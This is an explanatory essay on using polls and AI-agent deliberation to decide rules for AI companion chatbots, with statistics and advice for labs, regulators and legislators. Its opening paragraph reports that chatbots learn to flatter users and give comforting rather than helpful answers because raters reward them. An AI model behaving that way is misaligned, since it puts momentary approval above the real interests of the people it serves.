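Even perfectly consistent ratings can mislead a company that builds companions, because raters judge an answer as soon as they read it and so reward what is comforting at that moment. The California committee's staff attributed chatbots' tendency to flatter users to training on human feedback, and SB 1119 would require operators to prevent "excessively sycophantic" responses to children. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly argue that health assistants might learn what patients find comforting instead of what helps them over time.

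### AI agents that represent people

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind propose a way to get more considered input from far more people. They had an AI agent interview each person about an issue and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Another agent drafted a policy and revised it after each round. This could let people contribute to many more decisions than they have time for, including technical ones and ones that depend on confidential company information.

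The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions among agents that represented invented people. The agents came up with ideas such as whistleblower protections for AI agents, but they always agreed in the earliest possible round, and the invented people were easily satisfied with the resulting text. The researchers therefore changed the task to dividing a budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another.

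They measured a person's influence by how close the group's budget came to the one that person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

If a person wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, and subtracting half of that from 100 gives a similarity of 80. Over 5,947 discussions, agents had more influence if they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences as numbers. They also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 instead of one of four other models. Someone who knew this, or could afford a better model, would have more influence over the result.

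The main test involved 746 Americans recruited through Prolific. Each tried three processes in random order: joining a discussion with four AI agents, having an agent speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for joining the discussion, 6.9 for having an agent speak for them, and 6.1 for the single AI.

In their summary, Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and in-person participation. That figure comes from one of three satisfaction measures, and the same calculation gives about 58% for the direct comparison of the three processes and 40% for the ratings people gave during them. Agents did better on perceived fairness, closing 82% of the gap.

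Participants didn't deliberate with other people, so the experiment can't show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly or a deliberative poll. When asked to imagine that comparison, they split evenly. Satisfaction is also an indirect measure of how well the agents represented people. Most participants agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, but one felt "steamrolled", and 80% were at least moderately worried that people could manipulate such a system. People who already used and liked AI were more satisfied with every process, and Prolific's users tend to see less risk in AI than the public does.

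Participants changed their preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 points after taking part in person and 13.9 points after an agent spoke for them. Some of this may be persuasion, but people with weak views give different answers when asked twice, and the experiment had no comparison group that only answered twice. On an unfamiliar question, such as what companion systems should be allowed to say to lonely adults, an agent might turn a passing thought from a short interview into a fluent argument that hides the person's uncertainty. The agent could reduce this risk by asking the same question twice in different words and telling the group when the answers conflict.

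## How much weight a poll should get

A poll can deserve a lot of weight in one decision and almost none in another, so it helps to work out what the decision depends on before checking the pollster's methods. Decisions about companion systems usually depend on how common a use is, what users experience, whether the use harms people, what the public will accept, or what the public values.

### Matching polls to decisions

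| What the decision depends on | Weight of a poll | Other evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| How common a use is | Partial: fair for common uses, weak for rare ones | Usage logs |
| What users experience | Partial | Interviews, and surveys that follow the same users over time |
| Whether a use causes harm | Poor | Randomised trials, long-term studies, incident reports |
| What the public will accept | Direct | Results from several wordings |
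| What the public values | Direct | Deliberative polls, questions that include costs |

A poll is direct evidence of what people accept and value, because those are opinions and pollsters ask the people who hold them. The answers still need interpreting. *How We Do Things with Surveys* (2025) argues that a survey is a kind of conversation, in which people use the few available answers to try to change the world as well as describe it. A parent who ticks "ban" may be telling the government to do something about AI companions, without having weighed a ban against age checks. The answer is then good evidence that this parent wants action, but weaker evidence about which action.

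Polls give only partial evidence about AI use, because people misremember, misread the question or click carelessly. They also give only partial evidence about experience. Users know better than anyone how a conversation felt, but a survey of current users leaves out everyone who quit. Approval is a poor guide to use. Dreksler and colleagues cite a study in which people were consistently less willing to use various autonomous AI systems than to support policies allowing them.

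A poll can make a helpful product look harmful. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people are lonely, and that 40% of the lonely and 10% of the rest start using a companion system. Of the 190 users, 120 are lonely, or 63%, compared with 22% of the 810 non-users. If the product then helps a quarter of the lonely users stop being lonely, the share of users who are lonely falls to 47%, which is still more than twice the share of non-users.

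Asking people whether chatbots do harm is not a reliable way to find out. Guingrich and Graziano noted in *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) that many people assume relationships with chatbots damage social health, although researchers knew little about their effects. In their study, regular users said the relationships were good for their social lives, while non-users expected them to be harmful. The users could not know how their lives would have gone without the chatbot, and the non-users were guessing. Such beliefs also change easily. Chang and colleagues reported that at Meta's 2023 forum, agreement that people will feel less lonely with AI chatbots rose by 10.6 points in Spain over one weekend, though the chatbots' real effect on loneliness can hardly have changed in that time.

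A randomised trial avoids the selection problem, because chance decides who gets the product. But a trial lasting a few weeks is too short to observe dependence that takes a year to develop. And if one user in 10,000 comes to serious harm, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 90% chance of recording no case. Detecting harms that rare requires incident reports and studies that follow very large numbers of users for years.

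### Seven checks

Once a reader knows that a poll can answer the question, seven checks show how far to trust it.

The exact question is the first thing to check, because the other checks depend on it. A poll result deserves little weight if the reader can't find the wording and all the answer options. The full breakdown matters as much as the wording. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British government survey in which 28% thought AI had more risks than benefits, 14% thought it had more benefits than risks, and the largest group, 43%, thought the two were equal. The 28% alone suggests low pessimism, but it is twice the share who saw more benefits than risks.

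A poll's definition of the technology should match what the decision covers. A poll about "AI girlfriends" is weak support for a law that also covers ChatGPT, unless respondents knew the law would cover it.

The share who are not sure shows how much room opinion has to move. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that such people are a bit like undecided voters. In one Pew survey, 43% of adults expected AI to harm them personally, 24% expected it to benefit them, and 33% were not sure. If everyone who is unsure eventually takes a side, the share of them needed to overturn the result is

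share needed = ½ × (1 + lead ÷ unsure)

Here the lead is 19 points, so the result would flip if more than 79% of the unsure respondents came to expect a benefit. When the lead is larger than the share of respondents who are unsure, they can't overturn it.

A reader should next check whether any pollster has asked the question with reversed or alternative wording. If none has, a majority in the low fifties on an agree-or-disagree statement should count as a tie.

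The sample matters most for small percentages, which careless answers can inflate severalfold. It also helps to check that a poll surveyed real people. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *AI use needs a cautionary pause* describes an Axios article on trust in doctors and nurses that cited findings from the start-up Aaru, which turned out to come from computer simulations rather than interviews.

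A sponsor's poll result deserves more weight when it goes against the sponsor's interest, or when an opponent gets a similar result using its own question.

Asking the same question again shows whether opinion is changing. A German project called MeMo:KI did this from 2020 to 2024 with regular surveys of about 1,000 people. But if the question is leading, every repeat will be wrong in the same direction. To test the finding itself, a different pollster has to ask in different words.

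The table applies the checks to the voter poll that Americans for Responsible Innovation ran in February 2025.

| Check | What the voter poll shows |
|---|---|
| Exact question | Published, with full results |
| Definition | Chatbots that form romantic or erotic relationships; leaves out friendship and emotional support |
| "Not sure" share | 15% neither agreed nor disagreed that offering them is acceptable, against a lead of 37 points |
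| Other wording | Statements to agree or disagree with, which inflates agreement |
| Sample | About 2,075 registered voters over three days; the ±2 margin makes no allowance for weighting |
| Sponsor | An advocacy group that wants stronger rules on AI |
| Repetition | Another sponsor also found overwhelming support for keeping sexual chatbots from minors |

The poll is therefore strong evidence that voters want to keep erotic chatbots away from children under 16, and fair evidence that most voters disapprove of companies offering such products at all. According to MacKenzie, the group's announcement also reported that 63% of voters were somewhat or very concerned about chatbots built for romance. But concern doesn't show which policy people want, and none of these results shows what voters think of chatbots that offer only friendship.

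### Three polls on one ban

In an invented example, three pollsters ask whether the government should ban companion systems for minors, and 74%, 61% and 52% of respondents say yes. Each poll has a margin of error of 3 points.

A simple average of the three polls is 62.3%, and its margin would be 3/√3, or 1.7 points, if sampling were the only source of error. But two polls with 3-point margins should rarely differ by more than about 4 points, and these differ by as much as 22. Something other than sampling is affecting the results, most likely the wording of the questions.

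A better approach treats each poll as one draw from the many reasonable ways of asking the question. The spread of the results then measures the effect of wording and sampling together:

standard deviation = √[((74 − 62.3)² + (61 − 62.3)² + (52 − 62.3)²) ÷ 2] = 11.1

standard error of the mean = 11.1 ÷ √3 = 6.4

95% interval = 62.3 ± 4.30 × 6.4 = 62 ± 27

The multiplier is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96 because three results give only a rough idea of how much results vary with wording. It comes from Student's t-distribution, which statisticians use for small samples. The interval runs from 35% to 90%, so the polls don't prove that a majority supports the ban. But on the same assumptions, and with no earlier reason to expect either outcome, there is about a 90% chance that average support is above 50%.

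Interviewing more people would hardly help, because sampling accounts for only about 2% of the variance. Another poll with a new wording would help much more:

| Evidence | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three polls (74%, 61%, 52%) | 62% | 35% to 90% |
| Plus a fourth at 63% | 63% | 48% to 77% |
| Plus a fourth at 45% | 58% | 38% to 78% |
| Plus a fourth at 63% and a fifth at 62% | 62% | 53% to 72% |

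Even a fourth result as low as 45% narrows the interval, because four polls give a better estimate of the spread than three. It also rightly lowers the mean.

Reading the questions can narrow the interval without any new polling. Suppose only the 52% poll offered "not sure", and 18% chose it while 30% opposed the ban. Among people who took a side, 52/82 or 63% were in favour. The three results become 74%, 61% and 63%, and the interval shrinks to 66 ± 17. But it now describes only people who took a side, and a legislator may also want to know how many did not.

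The calculation assumes that results from different wordings scatter evenly around the public's average view. If child safety campaigners paid for all three polls, the results could all be too high, and you couldn't tell from the calculation. A poll paid for by their opponents would then be more informative than another from the campaigners.

A deliberative poll narrows the range differently, by reducing the effect of wording. Suppose 400 people answer all three questions, spend a weekend hearing and discussing both sides, then answer again, with support at 66%, 63% and 60%. The mean is 63%. The spread between wordings gives a margin of 7.5 points, and chance in who took part gives one of 4.9 points. Together they give a margin of √(7.5² + 4.9²), or about 9 points, so the interval runs from 54% to 72%.

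Discussion doesn't always bring people's answers closer together, and at the Meta forum it hardly did so in Brazil. It can also shift the average answer. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), substantial net changes of opinion are not uncommon in deliberative polls. So a deliberative poll estimates what people would think after learning more, which may differ from what they think now.

Deliberative polls are expensive, and replacing the participants with AI doesn't yet work. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tried it with a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. For each AI model tested, the study built 498 agents from real participants' survey records, gave them summaries of both sides' arguments and had them debate. The agents reproduced neither the panel's opening opinions nor the way those opinions changed.

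### Whose opinion should count

Even a perfect poll leaves open how much the result should bind anyone. People who agree on the numbers disagree about this.

Some argue that majority views should be binding because everyone bears the effects. A woman who never opens a companion app may still find fewer people to date, or have a son whose friends confide only in chatbots. Majorities already decide where bars may open, for similar reasons. But whether AI has these effects on others is a factual question, and a poll is poor evidence for answering it. If most people expect harm to society, a poll can show that they are worried, but someone still has to find out whether they are right.

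Others argue that weak opinions should count for little. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which surveyed AI researchers and the public, warns that such answers don't show how people weigh an issue against their other concerns or whether they would act on their beliefs. If 600 people in 1,000 mildly dislike AI partners and 20 depend on one for company, a simple count ignores how much more the 20 have to lose.

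But people with weak opinions may still have a lot at stake. A night-shift worker who has had no time to think about chatbots may have a child who uses one. Discounting hesitant answers would also give more say to people in higher social positions, who are more willing to give an opinion about AI. When opinions are weak, decision-makers can give people better information and ask again before making anything permanent.

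John Stuart Mill set a strict limit on majorities in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that society may use force against an adult's will only to prevent harm to others, not for that adult's own good. He didn't count disapproval as harm. He wrote that a person's feeling for his own opinion is no more comparable to the feeling of someone offended by it than an owner's wish to keep his purse is to a thief's wish to take it. On this view, non-users' distaste for AI romance gives them no claim over what an adult does alone with a chatbot.

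Mill did not apply the principle to children, and he was unsure about people who profit from a vice. He thought gambling must be tolerated but saw arguments on both sides about whether someone should be free to keep a gambling house. A company that designs a chatbot to keep lonely people talking is more like the keeper of a gambling house than a gambler. Mill's argument is therefore strong against punishing or blocking adult users but much weaker against rules on how companies design and sell the product, so public opinion can reasonably carry more weight on those rules.

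Before the discussions at the Meta forum, Americans aged 44 and under were 20 to 40 points more likely than older participants to support proposals to let people use chatbots for romance, for any legal purpose and for help with human relationships. American men were about 20 points more likely than women to support letting people use chatbots in any way they like, including romance. A national majority against AI romance may therefore consist largely of people who are unlikely to want it.

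The opposite worry is that ignoring polls leaves the decisions to companies and experts. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* observes that while people debate how much freedom to give AI agents, companies are already deploying them and decisions are "de facto being made". Experts may know more about the technology than the public, but they also have more to gain from it. In the surveys that Yam discussed, 76% of AI experts expected AI to benefit them personally, against 24% of the public, and she pointed out that the experts work in the field.

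This argument shows that the public should have a say, and polls are only one way to give it a say, along with elections, courts and public hearings. Polls have the advantage of reaching people who would never attend a hearing.

### "Surveys Considered Harmful?"

In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) make the most direct challenge to that advantage. They reviewed 44 academic papers that surveyed the public about AI, and ran their own pilot survey of 282 people in six countries.

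The review found a good deal of careless practice in the 44 papers. Only 6 reported testing their materials with interviews or focus groups, 15 did not disclose who funded them, and 11 had no author from the countries they studied. Fourteen claimed nationally representative samples, but such samples can still produce errors about small groups. In Britain, one national survey put smoking among Bangladeshi women at 1% and another put it at 6%, with no such discrepancy for the white majority.

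Tahaei and colleagues' deeper objection would hold even if every survey were accurate. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on planning, ranked ways of involving citizens on a ladder of eight rungs, and attitude surveys belong to the fourth, "consultation". Respondents don't choose the questions, seldom see the results and can't stop anyone from misusing them. A company can therefore run a survey, announce that it has listened and do what it had already planned. Tahaei and colleagues would prefer researchers to design surveys with the people affected. They don't want to discourage surveys altogether, but they say that even a perfect one would not change how powerful institutions use the results.

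Nobody seems to have published a direct reply. The closest is the GovAI review by Dreksler and colleagues, who cite the critique and accept that surveys are a limited form of participation. They defend surveys for other purposes, such as tracking AI's effects on people and letting those affected make their views heard with little burden on them. Yam similarly defends polls, saying that debate about AI has mostly taken place among insiders and that polls bring ordinary people into it.

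The critique's figures also need care, because they describe what academic authors reported, which doesn't prove that the results were wrong, and the review left out organisations such as Pew and Gallup. Its argument about power is harder to answer, because even an accurate poll gives respondents no control. But the alternatives include far fewer people. During its presidency of the Council of the EU, Belgium convened a panel of 60 people on AI, each of whom had far more influence than a poll respondent, while everyone else in the country had none. The methods work better together. A small group of companion users, former users and parents can choose which questions matter, and a large poll can then show whether the rest of the public agrees with them.

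### A lab setting defaults

A default applies to everyone who never opens the settings, including people who came for help with a spreadsheet, so the general public's view should get more weight for a default than for an option that an adult has to switch on. For such an option, users' experience and evidence of harm should count for more.

The lab should ask about the exact behaviour it is deciding on. At the Meta forum, 76% of German participants ended up in favour of letting chatbots use emotional cues to offer support, if the user knows about it. Only 56% favoured conversational tactics that draw out a user's deepest thoughts and feelings. A general question about "emotional AI" would have hidden that difference. On this evidence, a sensible default is a chatbot that responds to feelings a user shows but doesn't try to draw them out.

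The forum's broad support for limiting chatbots to friendship also favours a friendly default, but it is weaker evidence against a romantic mode for verified adults. Still, more participants opposed romantic use than favoured it, so a lab that offers such a mode should say openly that it relies on an argument like Mill's and not on public approval.

Reversing a default may be hard on users even when it is technically easy for labs. In *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), people with AI companions reported that changes by the company, such as retired models and new guardrails, disrupted their relationships more than public opinion or their social circles did. Waiting to allow romance would do existing users little harm, but allowing it now and withdrawing it next year may feel to some of them like a bereavement. Labs should therefore loosen such settings gradually, starting with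 a small trial that has a published end date. The trial should measure benefits as well as harms, because caution makes adults who would benefit wait. Labs can follow public opinion more freely on small matters of tone.

Several companies can share the cost of polling. For Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, Meta, Microsoft, PayPal and others asked 503 people in the United States and India about agents. A similar forum on companion systems would be more credible if people without a stake in the products chose the questions.

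### A regulator writing a rule

A regulator can often demand usage data, so it should not rely on polls to estimate how many people use companion systems heavily. Polls are more useful for learning which protections people want and what they would give up for them. For example, an age check may require adults to show identity documents. If a poll question leaves this out, it measures support for an age check without that requirement, which may not be possible.

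The poll should use the same definition as the draft rule, word for word if respondents can understand it. If they can't, the definition in the rule may also be unclear to the public.

Some opinions are firm enough to base rules on, such as the wish to know when one is dealing with AI, which the 2025 forum found again. A duty to disclose would also be little burden to keep if opinion changed. The regulator can treat details as provisional, such as how often a chatbot reminds users to take a break or which products count as companions, and set a date to review them. Collecting identity documents should require stronger evidence than majority support because it is harder to undo, since a later repeal can't recover leaked data.

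Regulators should also publish what they did with the answers. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a paper subtitled "Policymakers are not really listening to Citizen Concerns about AI", assesses whether officials gave any evidence of having used the feedback from each government consultation. A short table would be enough, listing each main finding with the clause it changed or the reason it changed nothing.

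### A legislator facing a vote

A legislator has less time and usually has to accept or reject a bill that someone else wrote. They should first look for a poll about what the bill does, since a poll about its general aim may produce quite different results. If the only polls come from campaigners, the legislator should read one from each side and look for what both sets of respondents accept.

Deliberative polls on actual bills would help more. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025 on the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which covers decision-making algorithms, not chatbots. It had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The format is a good model, but the Colorado group was too small to show which side led in a close vote, because a result near 50%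 from 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 points.

A deliberative poll also doesn't predict how voters will react. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* explains that a good sample should, in theory, show what the whole population would think if it could deliberate under similar conditions, and that advocates admit most people usually won't deliberate. A legislator can use the result as a reason for a vote but should still expect to explain that vote.

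On present evidence, a legislator who votes to keep sexual chatbots away from children can be confident of public support. Opinion is much less settled on restrictions for adults, or on chatbots that offer only friendship, and Mill's objection applies to any rule aimed at users. These restrictions should expire after a few years unless the legislature renews them. An expiry date may lead companies to delay complying in the hope that the law will lapse. But Bullock and colleagues expect opinion on these subjects to change quickly as AI and the laws on it develop, and the public seems comfortable with revision. In one project that OpenAI funded, 85% of participants supported updating AI policies regularly as new issues arise.

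Recent events can also sway a poll's results. Dreksler and colleagues note that nuclear accidents such as Fukushima turned opinion against nuclear power. A poll taken in the weeks after a widely reported death linked to AI will probably show unusually high support for a ban, so a legislator who can wait should have the question asked again a few months later.
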